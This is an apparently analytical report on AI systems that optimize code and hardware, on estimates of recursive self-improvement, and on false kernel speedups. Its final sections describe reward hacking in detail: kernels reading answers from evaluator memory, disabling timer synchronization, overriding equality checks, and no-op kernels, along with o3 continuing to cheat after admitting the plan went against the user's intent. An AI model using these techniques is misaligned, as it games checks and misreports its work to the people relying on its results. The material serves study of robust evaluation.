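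Both figures come from simulation. A single SPEC test can take over 12 hours to simulate, and a multi-core test can take two to four days. The team therefore simulated shorter stretches of each program during the search and used the long versions only to validate promising policies. Some policies did well on the short runs but not on the long ones. The language models sometimes produced policies that exceeded the 48 KB limit for the policy's own records, and researchers had to check by hand that the final designs could be built in hardware.

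*CHIA* (2026), which presents a framework for AI-driven hardware design, also describes an early ArchAgent experiment in which AlphaEvolve exploited a poorly enforced check in the simulator to drop memory traffic and appear faster. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) repeats the 5.3% and 0.9% results and applies the approach to prefetching, which loads data before a program needs it.

The size of the reported compiler gain depends heavily on the baseline. The May account says that AlphaEvolve provided insights for compiler strategies that cut the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. This closely matches a figure in *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the LLVM compiler's rule for when to inline a function, meaning to replace a call to it with a copy of its code. Inlining can make a program larger by duplicating code, or smaller by letting the compiler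 delete parts that the program no longer needs.

The compiler checks that each inlining step is legal before it applies the rule, so the rule can't make the compiled program incorrect. AlphaEvolve started with a rule that never inlined and scored each candidate by the compiled size of one of Google's internal search programs. After a day and a half, the evolved rule made the program 5.23% smaller than LLVM's standard rule did. Chen and colleagues then let AlphaEvolve write rules with adjustable numbers and used a separate tuner to set those numbers. This reached a reduction of more than 5% in about five hours and lowered the share of unusable candidates from over 65% to 13%.

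The best rule also worked on code it had not seen, reducing the size of more than ten other production programs by an average of 8.79%. Google already had a neural network for the same decision, trained about two years earlier, that reduced the size by 8.52%, so the evolved rule's programs were only about 0.3% smaller than the network's. The rule's main advantage is that it is 143 lines of ordinary code, so it needs no retraining and no neural network inside the compiler.

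Chen and colleagues found it much harder to make programs faster than to make them smaller. Running time is a noisier score than size, and each measurement takes longer. They used the compiler itself as the test program and again started from a rule that always returned "no". With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search stalled after 60 rounds at a rule that made the program 2.4% slower than LLVM's standard rule did. Gemini 3 Pro failed to beat the standard rule in 100 rounds, which took about a week. It succeeded only when the team let it continue from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule.

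The May account also claims a 20% reduction in write amplification for Spanner, Google's database. Spanner's storage system first writes new data to files and later merges those files into larger ones (compaction), so it writes the same data several times. Write amplification is the total amount written divided by the amount the user asked to store. If Spanner had written 10 GB for every gigabyte stored, a 20% reduction would bring that to 8 GB.

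AlphaEvolve refined the heuristics that control compaction, the process that merges the database's files. Merging less often reduces writes, but it can slow reads, because the database has to search more files, and it can leave outdated copies on disk for longer. Google does not say whether reads slowed or disk use grew, or whether the 20% figure comes from a test or from production.

Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced AlphaEvolve's July 2026 release in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. They explain that customers run the evaluator on their own machines and send the scores back to Google. Several customers have used it on training code or kernels. Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its models with a search that went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, or about one every five minutes. Schrödinger, which makes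 software for molecular simulation, reports roughly a fourfold speedup in training and running its models. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve to write kernels for the AMD GPUs in its Frontier supercomputer, and set numerical accuracy rules for each candidate. The laboratory calls the work "an encouraging first step" and does not report a speedup.

### MaxKernel

Google has also built a kernel search that does not use AlphaEvolve. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that write TPU kernels. One agent plans an optimization and another writes the code. The system then repairs compilation errors, tests the kernel, tunes its tile sizes, and records where the kernel spends its time, which informs the next plan. After five rounds, the system keeps the fastest kernel that passed the tests. The most successful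 variant runs five searches in parallel and picks the best result.

One of the agents writes the tests before the search begins, and the system freezes them so that the agents writing the kernel can't change them. This does not make up for any test that the first agent failed to include. The permitted absolute and relative errors are both 0.01 for most tasks and 0.1 for a few. Wang and colleagues timed the kernels on TPU v6e chips with a profiler that records only the time spent on the chip.

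MaxKernel's parallel variant produced a correct kernel for each of the 50 tasks in JAXBench, a collection of TPU workloads. On 34 of them, its kernel ran faster than the code XLA produces from an ordinary implementation. The geometric mean speedup was 1.62×, counting any kernel slower than XLA's as 1×.

Wang and colleagues tested independent sampling by asking the same model for 100 kernels per task without letting it see any results, and it produced a working kernel for only 10 of the 50 tasks. The model evidently needs compiler feedback to write TPU kernels. This does not settle whether evolution beats independent sampling, because MaxKernel's agents could also look up documentation and the comparison did not equalize token counts.

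Eight of the tasks come with kernels that experts tuned by hand. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that MaxKernel reached a geometric mean speedup over XLA of 2.32× on these eight "production kernels", against 2.02× for the experts, an advantage of about 15%. But their detailed results give means of 2.69× and 2.43×, an advantage of 11%. The individual speedups match the second pair.

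| Task | Expert kernel | MaxKernel, parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Flash attention | 2.47× | 2.37× |
| Grouped-query attention | 2.40× | 2.51× |
| Multi-head latent attention | 4.26× | 3.87× |
| Sparse attention | 2.45× | 5.03× |
| Paged attention | 2.41× | 6.74× |
| Ragged paged attention | 4.65× | 1.42× |
| Plain matrix multiplication | 1.03× | 1.03× |
| Grouped matrix multiplication | 1.69× | 2.39× |

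MaxKernel beats the expert kernels on four tasks, loses on three and ties on one. Its lead in the average depends on paged attention, a method for serving language models that stores the data for earlier tokens in fixed-size blocks. Without that task, the mean speedups would be 2.43× for the experts and 2.36× for MaxKernel. On ragged paged attention, which handles texts of different lengths together, the expert kernel is more than three times as fast as MaxKernel's. The results suggest that MaxKernel is roughly level with experts overall, with large differences in both directions on individual tasks. Neither gains much on plain matrix multiplication, where XLA's code is already close to the best known.

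The word "production" also needs some care, because the MaxKernel experiment measured isolated operations, and Wang and colleagues do not report that Google uses the new kernels in any service. *JAXBench* (Janapa Reddi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from models in MaxText, a public library, and its expert kernels from Tokamax, another public library. The benchmark's designers tuned the tile sizes of those kernels, so MaxKernel was not compared with a weak baseline.

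They also tried MaxKernel on operations from recent open models, and the size of the gain again depended on the baseline. MaxKernel cut running time by 8.7% compared with a hand-written kernel for latent attention. Compared with standard code with no custom kernel, it sped up one operation in DeepSeek-V4 by 7.85× and the training step for a layer of Qwen3-Next by 4.70×. It also fixed a crash in an existing attention kernel with almost no loss of speed.

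### KernelEvolve at Meta

*KernelEvolve* (2025, updated July 2026) describes a kernel search that Meta runs in production. The system writes kernels for the models that choose which ads people see. These kernels run on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and on MTIA, Meta's own accelerator. According to the paper, the system runs continuously and supplies kernels for hundreds of models that serve billions of users a day.

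The search keeps a graph of kernels, chooses promising ones to modify, and scores each new version by its speedup over compiled PyTorch code. A kernel that fails to compile or gives wrong results scores zero, whereas KernelFoundry gives some credit to a kernel that compiles but does not work. The language models' training data included little or no MTIA code, so the system adds Meta's hardware documentation to their prompts.

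The reported speedups over PyTorch range from 1.25× for an operation that retrieves candidate advertisements to 17× for part of a normalization step on MTIA, with 4.6× for attention in a small Llama model. A general-purpose library like PyTorch may be poorly tuned for a new chip that only one company uses, so the 17× is better evidence of how much room there was for improvement on MTIA than of how the kernel would compare with an expert's. The team does say that its kernels are competitive with expert work and that development time fell from weeks to hours.

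For Meta, having a kernel at all can matter more than having a fast one. Its advertising models use more than 200 data-preparation operations, such as sorting numbers into ranges or shortening lists. If an accelerator lacks a kernel for even one of them, Meta may have to run the preparation on separate servers and send the results over the network. Even a kernel of ordinary speed would avoid this extra step, which the team estimates adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to a request that has to finish in under 100.

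Most of this work speeds up advertising models rather than the language models that write the kernels, which are Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Meta's own. Only a few results, such as the one for Llama, could reduce the computing time a later search needs.

### Who has checked the figures

Google measured its own gains in Borg, Gemini's training, attention and Spanner, and Meta measured its own kernels. Google's later announcements repeat the earlier figures without new measurements. The customers' results are testimonials on Google's website. InfoQ points out in *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) that the July release had no independent benchmarks. Researchers at Berkeley and Cornell helped write the papers on caches and compilers, but they worked with Google staff.

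The production figures are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Nobody outside Google can rerun the scheduler on its fleet or time Gemini's training with the old heuristic. An outsider could test the published Borg formula on another company's jobs, but the result would not confirm or refute the 0.7% figure. The cache experiments are easier to check because they use public workload recordings and a simulator that many researchers already have. MaxKernel is the easiest. Google has released its code and the expert kernels are public, so anyone with access to a TPU v6e could repeat the comparison on the eight tasks.

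Google had good reason to get the Borg and Gemini results right, since it runs both changes at its own expense and a worse scheduler would have reduced capacity across its whole fleet. Neither change could corrupt a result, which rules out the most common reason a reported speedup is false. It is reasonable to believe both gains are real, but their exact size is known only from Google's own reports.

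## How much faster does the search itself become?

Google's figures measure savings across its computing fleet and in Gemini's training. Even if accurate, they don't measure how much faster AlphaEvolve has become. An AlphaEvolve run spends its time calling Gemini to write edits, evaluating those edits, and waiting for free machines. The four changes in the 2025 paper could shorten these steps in later runs, but only under certain conditions.

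| Change | What it could shorten | When |
|---|---|---|
| Borg's ranking formula | Waiting for machines | As soon as Google rolled it out |
| Tile-size heuristic | Evaluation, if the evaluator trains a model with this kernel | Once the kernel was in use |
| TPU circuit | Nothing directly, since it saves power and chip area | When the new chip enters service |
| Attention code | Model calls, if the same model writes the candidates | After a deployment that Google has not reported |

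If AlphaEvolve received a proportional share of the 0.7% of compute that the Borg formula recovers, it could test about 1,007 candidates on the machines that used to handle 1,000. The formula does not make individual evaluations faster.

The tile-size heuristic speeds up Gemini's training, which isn't part of a search, so it normally helps later searches only through the next Gemini model. Some searches could benefit sooner, because Novikov and colleagues allow for evaluators that score each candidate by training a machine-learning model.

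### Where a run spends its time

Suppose Gemini takes three minutes to write an edit. If testing the edit takes 20 seconds, model calls make up 90% of the run, and doubling Gemini's speed shortens the run by 45%. If the test takes 100 hours, doubling Gemini's speed shortens the run by about 0.025%.

Many machines can share those 100 hours of machine time. Novikov and colleagues warn that, unless the work is split this way, long evaluations limit how many changes the search can build on one another. Their best matrix-multiplication program took 15 successive changes. At 100 hours per test, 15 changes would take two months on one machine, but about 16 hours if 100 machines split each test evenly. Gemini's share of the elapsed time would then rise from 0.05% to almost 5%, so a faster Gemini would start to make a difference to the search's speed.

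### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a job when only part of it gets faster. If that part takes a share p of the job's time and becomes s times as fast, the job takes 1 − p + p/s of its original time, a saving of p(1 − 1/s). The saving never exceeds p, and the speedup of the whole job never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes.

Even an infinitely fast Gemini kernel could save no more than the kernel's share of training time, which is 5.3%. If "23%" means the kernel takes 23% less time, the limit is 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%.

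Repeating the same speedup on one kernel saves less training time each round, because the kernel takes up a shrinking share of that time. After ten successive speedups of 1.23×, the kernel would be almost eight times as fast as the experts' version, but training time would have fallen by only 4.7%. Ten successive 1% cuts in training time would reduce it by 9.6%, to 0.99¹⁰ or 90.4% of the original, but would require improvements to other parts of the training code.

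The hardware also limits how much faster a kernel can get. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. Google has not published the efficiency of the Gemini kernel. If it were 50% today, reaching 100% would save roughly another 2% of training time.

### When one gain leads to another

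So far, each saving stands alone. With feedback, a saving helps produce further savings, for instance because a cheaper training run yields a better model, which then writes better kernels. Let the first gain be g, and let each gain cause another that is r times as large. The total is

g + rg + r²g + … = g/(1 − r), provided r is below 1

If each round's gain is r times the previous one, a first gain of 1% grows to a total of 2% when r is 0.5 and 10% when r is 0.9. These totals simply add the percentages, which works only while they are small. With r at 0.9 and six months per round, the first ten rounds would take five years and deliver 6.5 percentage points of the 10%.

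If r is exactly 1, each gain leads to another of the same size, and the total grows without limit. If r is above 1, each gain is larger than the last. At r = 1.1, the tenth gain is about 2.4 times the first. For the gains to keep growing, the search must get better at finding improvements at least as fast as they become harder to find.

Gains count toward r only if they would not have happened otherwise. If AlphaEvolve saves 1% every year because Google keeps giving it new kernels, r could still be zero, so a steady run of successes is weak evidence of feedback.

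### Anthropic's training-code task

The largest published speedups on a task of this kind come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that the company repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52× by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

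Anthropic cautions that its 52× is not a real-world training speedup, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Google's 1.23× is not comparable, because its tile-size heuristic improved on one that experts had already designed. The comparison between Claude models is more informative because it uses the same test for all of them, and it shows that they have become much better at optimizing code against a fixed score.

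Even so, the test does not measure r. Claude improved between the two dates for many reasons, including more computing power and the work of human researchers, and the test can't show how much came from code that earlier versions of Claude had made faster. A large speedup on one task also doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same factor. If running such code took half of all research time, a 3× speedup would make research 1.5 times as fast, a 52× speedup would make it 1.96 times as fast, and no speedup could make it more than twice as fast.

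Anthropic has met the same limit in its own work. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and code review then became a bottleneck. The company thinks the eightfold increase overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

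### An estimate of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues use that poll in a rough estimate of how strongly AI progress feeds on itself. They ask when progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human labor or computing hardware, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Capability in their model is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The estimate has three links:

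| Link | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From research effort to algorithmic efficiency | 1 | Both have roughly tripled each year |
| From capability to research effort | About 9% per ECI point | Fourfold output after a rise of 16 points |
| From efficiency to capability | 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase | How ECI rises with training compute |

Algorithmic efficiency here means how little computing a model needs to reach a given level of capability. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the product of the three links exceeds 1. With the first link at 1 and the third at 6.5, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. The estimate is only 9%, which makes the product about 0.6. This product plays much the same role as r, so a lasting 1% gain would eventually grow to about 2.5%.

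That number can change a lot if one input is replaced with another figure from the same paper. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If research effort depends on labor only to that extent, a fourfold increase in each researcher's output raises total effort by about 1.6 times, and r falls to about 0.2. Another estimate they cite is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that for the first link, with everything else unchanged, raises r to about 1.2.

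Two of the paper's nine authors work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and they describe the calibration as "very loose" in a research note (METR, 2026). METR considers the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also think the second link is getting stronger, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The estimate is therefore better evidence that feedback exists and needs measuring than that it is safely below the threshold.

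It also describes AI research as a whole, in which a better model can help with everything from data to model design. Feedback through a single kernel is much weaker. If Google uses a 1% cut in Gemini's training time to train for correspondingly longer, Gemini gains about 0.065 ECI points, a fifteenth of the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. For that loop alone to reach r = 1, each additional ECI point would have to make the kernel about 18 times as fast (the kernel's share is 0.053, and 0.053 × 6.5 × ln 18 is about 1), which isn't possible for a kernel that is already reasonably efficient.

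### Delay

The time that one trip around the loop takes matters as well as r. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a "recursive reproduction number" that resembles r:

R = χa/σ

Here, a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. AlphaEvolve's results illustrate χ. Google put the tile-size heuristic into production, so its benefit reached later models. The circuit change could contribute almost nothing, because the synthesis tools made the same improvement independently.

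If R is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, but by at most a factor of R per cycle, however many computers or researchers are added. With R at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, they would grow by at most 44% a year. A company can also progress quickly with R below 1 by spending more, so Burtsev argues that a steep benchmark curve isn't enough to tell whether R is above 1.

According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without this. AlphaEvolve's loops, which take months or even years, are far from meeting the condition.

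Cutting engineers' work from months to days could matter more here than the 1%. Suppose a new model takes six months to develop, and three of them go to tuning kernels before training can start. Cutting the tuning to a week would shorten the cycle to about three and a quarter months. If engineers tune kernels while others prepare the data, the cycle might not get shorter. Google has not said which is closer to its practice.

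Feedback can also pass between companies. In Burtsev's model, an industry can have an R above 1 even when each company's own R is below 1. If two laboratories each had an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gained another 0.4 from the other's work, their joint R would be 1.1. Google already gives other companies some of the tools for this by selling AlphaEvolve and releasing MaxKernel's code, but nobody has measured how much either adds to the next round of research.

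### Are small gains worth the search?

Novikov and colleagues argue that small gains are worthwhile because Google runs these components repeatedly over long periods. In a fleet of a million machines, 0.7% would be 7,000 machines. The 1% saving may also apply beyond the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If Google divides its computing similarly and its experiments use the same kernel, its researchers can run slightly more experiments on the same chips.

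The search also uses computing time, and Google has not published how much for any of the four projects. If a search tested 2,000 candidates at 100 accelerator-hours each, a deliberately high figure, it would use 200,000 accelerator-hours. A 1% saving would recover that after 20 million accelerator-hours of training, or about 12 weeks on 10,000 accelerators. The real tile-size search probably used much less, since timing a kernel doesn't take 100 hours, so training a large model could easily save more computing time than the search used.

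The same search would be a poor investment if its only purpose were to speed up AlphaEvolve. If it made later searches cost 1% less, it would take another 100 searches of the same size to recover its cost. The economic case for these projects depends on the savings in Gemini's training and the rest of Google's workload, and any savings in later searches are an additional benefit.

### Do the gains run out?

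Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in optimizing inference, and less where it takes many, as in designing new model architectures. This could produce what they call a growth spurt. If training consists of two processes that each take half of the time, and AI can speed up only the second, doubling that process's speed cuts the total time to 75% of the original. Doubling it again cuts the total to 62.5%, but further speedups can't bring it below 50%. Progress then slows until AI can help with the first process too.

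Faster kernels also contribute much less than past algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such progress made training a model to the level of GPT-2 700 times faster between 2019 and 2026. Matching that would take about 650 successive 1% cuts in training time. Larger gains probably have to come from work with more room for improvement, such as model design. Novikov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve is also advancing "neural network building blocks", but they gave no figures.

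New hardware and new models keep creating more kernels to tune. A tile size that is nearly perfect on one TPU may be poor on the next, and a new kind of attention needs a new kernel. Google can therefore expect AlphaEvolve to keep finding savings for years. But these savings add to the total without raising r, unless earlier savings brought about the new chips and models.

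## Which reported kernel speedups came from flaws in the evaluation?

Google reported modest kernel gains of 23% from the tile-size heuristic and 32% for attention. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a search that it said produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Outside users soon found that some of the largest speedups were false, and the company apologized. Other groups have since described similar failures in their own systems.

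### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer takes an operation written in PyTorch and writes a kernel for it in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe the system's four stages in *The AI CUDA Engineer*. First, an LLM rewrites the PyTorch code so that all of the operation's parameters are explicit inputs. Second, it translates this version into a working kernel, using error messages from failed attempts. Third, an evolutionary search looks for faster kernels, using prompts that list up to five earlier correct kernels from slowest to fastest. Fourth, the system archives finished kernels and shows the LLM those that most resemble a new task.

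Sakana ran the system on all 250 KernelBench tasks and reported a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's own code for 186 of them, with a median speedup of 1.52×. Across all 250 tasks the median was 1.34×, so even by Sakana's original figures, half of the tasks gained 34% or less. The claim of 10 to 100× described only the top of the range. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) gives the example of multiplication by a diagonal matrix, at about 57×. For work that already used CUDA kernels, the company claimed at most a fivefold gain.

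The announcement attracted attention partly because faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. In issue 401 of *Import AI*, his newsletter on AI research, Clark classed it as recursive self-improvement and expected such gains to compound as smarter systems designed better kernels for their successors. He also reported that some of the kernels were bogus.

Users of the social network X tested the kernels that Sakana had published. One kernel listed at a 150× speedup ran about three times slower than PyTorch, so the published figure was too high by a factor of about 450. A user called main_horse helped identify a cause: the evaluation code had a memory-handling flaw that let some kernels bypass the correctness check.

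Sakana had some warning of this. According to Halfacree, the company had already thrown out early results because kernels were reusing answers from a previous PyTorch run. Lange and colleagues also knew that METR had recently removed trivial and abnormal tasks from KernelBench, but they kept those tasks to compare their results with earlier ones. They relied on extra checks of their best kernels, but those checks evidently missed the memory flaw.

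By February 24, the company had admitted in a statement that its system had exploited the memory flaw "in a number of cases" and could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. It apologized to readers and promised a revised paper. An amended version of the original report says that the flaw affected "a small percentage of cases", but gives no count. Wiedemann and colleagues found 53 failures among 229 published kernels, but that isn't a count of kernels that exploited the flaw, because their stricter tests also reject kernels that are merely inaccurate.

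Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said the true gain was much lower, closer to 10% to 100% (1.1× to 2×) based on preliminary results, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarized in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

### The revised paper

Lange, Sun and colleagues published the promised revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. Sakana AI has replaced the text of its announcement page with the paper's abstract. The team ran a newer version of the system on the 200 KernelBench tasks that consist of single operations or short sequences of them. This version uses different language models and has LLMs screen each kernel for likely errors before it reaches a GPU. The revision does not correct the February figures one by one.

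The system's average speedup was 3.13×, which appeared to put it well ahead of Kevin-32B, a model that another team had trained specifically to write kernels. The Sakana team then looked at where the speedups came from and excluded every task they considered flawed, which lowered the average to 1.49×. Some of the false speedups had been between 50× and 120×.

The paper lists almost 90 flawed tasks, so the filter removed over two-fifths of the set. If both figures are simple averages over tasks, the excluded tasks averaged a speedup of about 5.2×. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from tasks that could not show whether a kernel was good.

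The 1.49× figure still depends on what counts as a flaw. Several criteria are numerical. For example, the team excluded a task if all its outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors can hide a wrong answer, or if its outputs barely changed when the inputs did. But the team excluded more than 70 tasks because an LLM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged that the PyTorch baseline was inefficient or did redundant work. METR's earlier filter had removed only 43 of the full 250 tasks. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which describes repairs by the benchmark's own designers, kept some of the tasks METR had removed, on the grounds that real models also contain unusual or redundant operations.

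A milder filter would probably have given a higher average. The filter also dropped whole tasks, even if the system had found a good kernel for them, and it can't remove kinds of false speedup that nobody has noticed. It is safest to read 1.49× as a rough estimate of what the system achieved on ordinary tasks.

### What went wrong in the measurements

Sakana's results contain more than one kind of false speedup, and other groups have found others. They differ in which part of the evaluation was flawed: the output check, the test inputs, the timing, the baseline, or the task itself.

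The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a memory flaw in the output check that lets kernels pass without doing any work. The evaluator reads their output from the same region of memory where the reference program left the correct answer. These kernels are extremely fast, but they are useless unless another program has already computed the answer.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives another example. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. OpenAI's o3 submitted a program that changed how PyTorch tests whether two values are equal, so that every comparison succeeded. The program needed almost no computing time because any output would pass.

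Poor test inputs can let a wrong kernel pass even when the comparison works properly. For example, the average squared difference between two long lists of random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, is always close to 2. With half a million pairs, it typically varies by about 0.004 between tests, so a kernel that ignored its inputs and returned 2 would almost always be within KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01. Lange and colleagues list the benchmark's mean squared error task among those whose output hardly depends on the input.

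Timing a GPU is difficult because the CPU does not wait for the work it issues to finish. The CPU places operations in queues, which CUDA calls streams, and a timer has to wait until the GPU has finished the work in every stream the kernel uses. KernelBench's timer waited only for the main stream, so a kernel could put its work on another stream and appear to finish early.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, found such a flaw in their own system. They trained a language model to write CUDA kernels by reinforcement learning, with the measured speedup as the reward. The model learned to create extra streams, which led the team to measure an average speedup of 18× that they call "entirely artificial", because the kernels using this trick did the same computation at the same speed as before. According to the project's web page, DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1*, 82 of the 250 kernels exploited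 the flaw. If the other 168 had averaged 3×, these 82 would have needed to average nearly 50× for the overall average to reach 18×.

Outside criticism seems to have contributed to changes in *CUDA-L1* too. A reader questioned the benchmarking method on the paper's Hugging Face page. The team replied that they had updated the public code to fix the time synchronization issue and had added comparisons with faster baselines.

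METR found that o3 got a false speedup on a kernel task by bypassing both the timer and the output check. The model had to write a fast kernel for a running sum. Its program searched the evaluator's memory for the correct answer and returned that instead of computing it. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU.

Timings can also be misleading when no candidate exploits the timer. According to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, dozens of the original KernelBench tasks finished within microseconds on an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs. One task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 13 microseconds. For tasks this short, the measured time may be mostly the time needed to launch the kernel.

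A slow baseline can also make a speedup misleading, even when the kernel is correct and the timing is accurate. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, so multiplying it by another matrix only scales each row of that matrix by one number. KernelBench's baseline for this operation builds the full diagonal matrix, zeros included, and performs an ordinary matrix multiplication. For a diagonal matrix with 4,096 rows, this takes about 4,096 times as many multiplications as necessary. A kernel that only scales the rows is much faster than this baseline, but one line of PyTorch that scales the rows is also much faster.

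Three papers report similar speedups on this task but treat them in opposite ways. Sakana's original announcement presented a 57× speedup as a success. In the revised paper, Lange and colleagues report 51× and give it as an example of a contaminated result. Li and colleagues reached 64× and feature it in their introduction. Their description is accurate, since the model did recognize that it could avoid the full multiplication. The speedup would be useful to someone whose code contains this mistake, but it does not show that the model can beat a competent programmer, which is how readers tend to understand a large kernel speedup.

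Sometimes the task requires no real computation. One KernelBench task runs a three-dimensional convolution, averages the result over all channels, and applies a softmax across the channels. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Only one channel is left after the averaging, so the output is always 1, whatever the convolution produced. A kernel from Sakana's newer system used this constant and appeared to be 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its answer is correct, but the shortcut works only because of an error in how the task was written.

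### Ways to avoid writing a kernel

A model can also satisfy the evaluator by leaving the original PyTorch operation in place. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) encountered this at the company Makora when they trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming. Their paper, *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describes six types of reward hack.

| Their name for it | What the program does |
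|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the original PyTorch operation and has no custom kernel |
| Identity kernel | Calls the original operation, then uses a custom kernel only to copy the result |
| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zero or multiply by one |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and discards its result |
| Ghost optimization | Contains an optimized version behind a condition that never selects it |
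| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel but never calls it |

None of these necessarily produces a wrong answer, and most would show a speedup of about 1× or slightly less. They matter because a reward based only on correctness and speed can favor them over honest attempts. The reward for a correct program with speedup s was

reward = 1/(1 + e^(0.8 − s))

and a program that failed to compile or gave a wrong result received 0. Calling the original operation gives s ≈ 1, which this formula turns into a reward of about 0.55. An honest attempt was riskier. Before training, GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel on its first try for 43.7% of the test tasks, and its kernels averaged 0.73× the speed of PyTorch's compiler. A correct kernel of that speed earns 0.48, so the expected reward for trying was roughly 0.21. Unless the evaluator detected the substitution, a model that never wrote a kernel would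 have earned more than twice as much as one that tried.

To prevent this, Makora used two checks. The first analyzes whether the program can reach its custom kernel, and programs that fail it get no reward. In the second, another copy of GPT-5 looks for hacks. The first check would not catch the identity kernel, because the program does run it, so the second has to recognize that the kernel does nothing useful.

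### Why a search finds these flaws

A search can exploit a flawed evaluator by accident. LLMs often write broken kernels, including ones that never store a result. A sound evaluator gives such a kernel a score of zero and the search discards it, but an evaluator with the memory flaw may give it the highest score in the run, because doing nothing takes almost no time.

False speedups also tend to rank above real ones, because a kernel that skips the work can run faster than the hardware allows for a correct kernel. A search that finds both a real 1.8× speedup and a false 100× speedup will select the false one.

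A longer search makes this more likely. We can apply the earlier assumption, that each candidate independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploiting a flaw, to searches on 250 tasks.

| Candidates per task | Tasks where at least one candidate exploits the flaw |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 or 3 |
| 40 | about 10 |
| 1,000 | about 158 |

Real speedups usually grow much more slowly than false ones, because the easy improvements come first. Even in a short search, a few false speedups can greatly raise the average. If 10 of the 250 tasks end with a false 100× speedup and the other 240 with a real 1.3×, the average is 5.2×, while the median stays at 1.3×. A large gap between the average and the median is therefore a reason to inspect the fastest kernels, though a few bad baselines can produce the same gap.

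The candidates are not independent. CUDA-L1's prompts contained two earlier kernels with their scores, and the method picked high-scoring kernels more often, so any exploit was likely to reappear as an example in later prompts. Reinforcement learning on the scores also made the model more likely to produce whatever had earned a high reward. Together, these mechanisms could have spread an exploit that was rare at first to the third of the kernels in which DeepReinforce found it.

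After one flaw is fixed, the search is still rewarded for exploiting others. Sakana's team made its evaluation code more robust after February, but its newer system still got most of its apparent speedup on KernelBench from flawed tasks. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has also seen new exploits appear after each repair, and they are often harder to detect.

### When the model appears to know

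Random bugs and selection can explain how a search comes to reward a kernel that does nothing. They explain o3's running-sum program less convincingly, because its comments describe the shortcut, including the plan to return the evaluator's answer if the program can find it. After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably claimed that its exploits were what the user wanted.

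Prompt instructions did little to stop o3 from cheating on a related task, speeding up training code. METR tried four additions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists with real research, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR notes that this scenario was rather contrived, and o3 may not have treated it as real.

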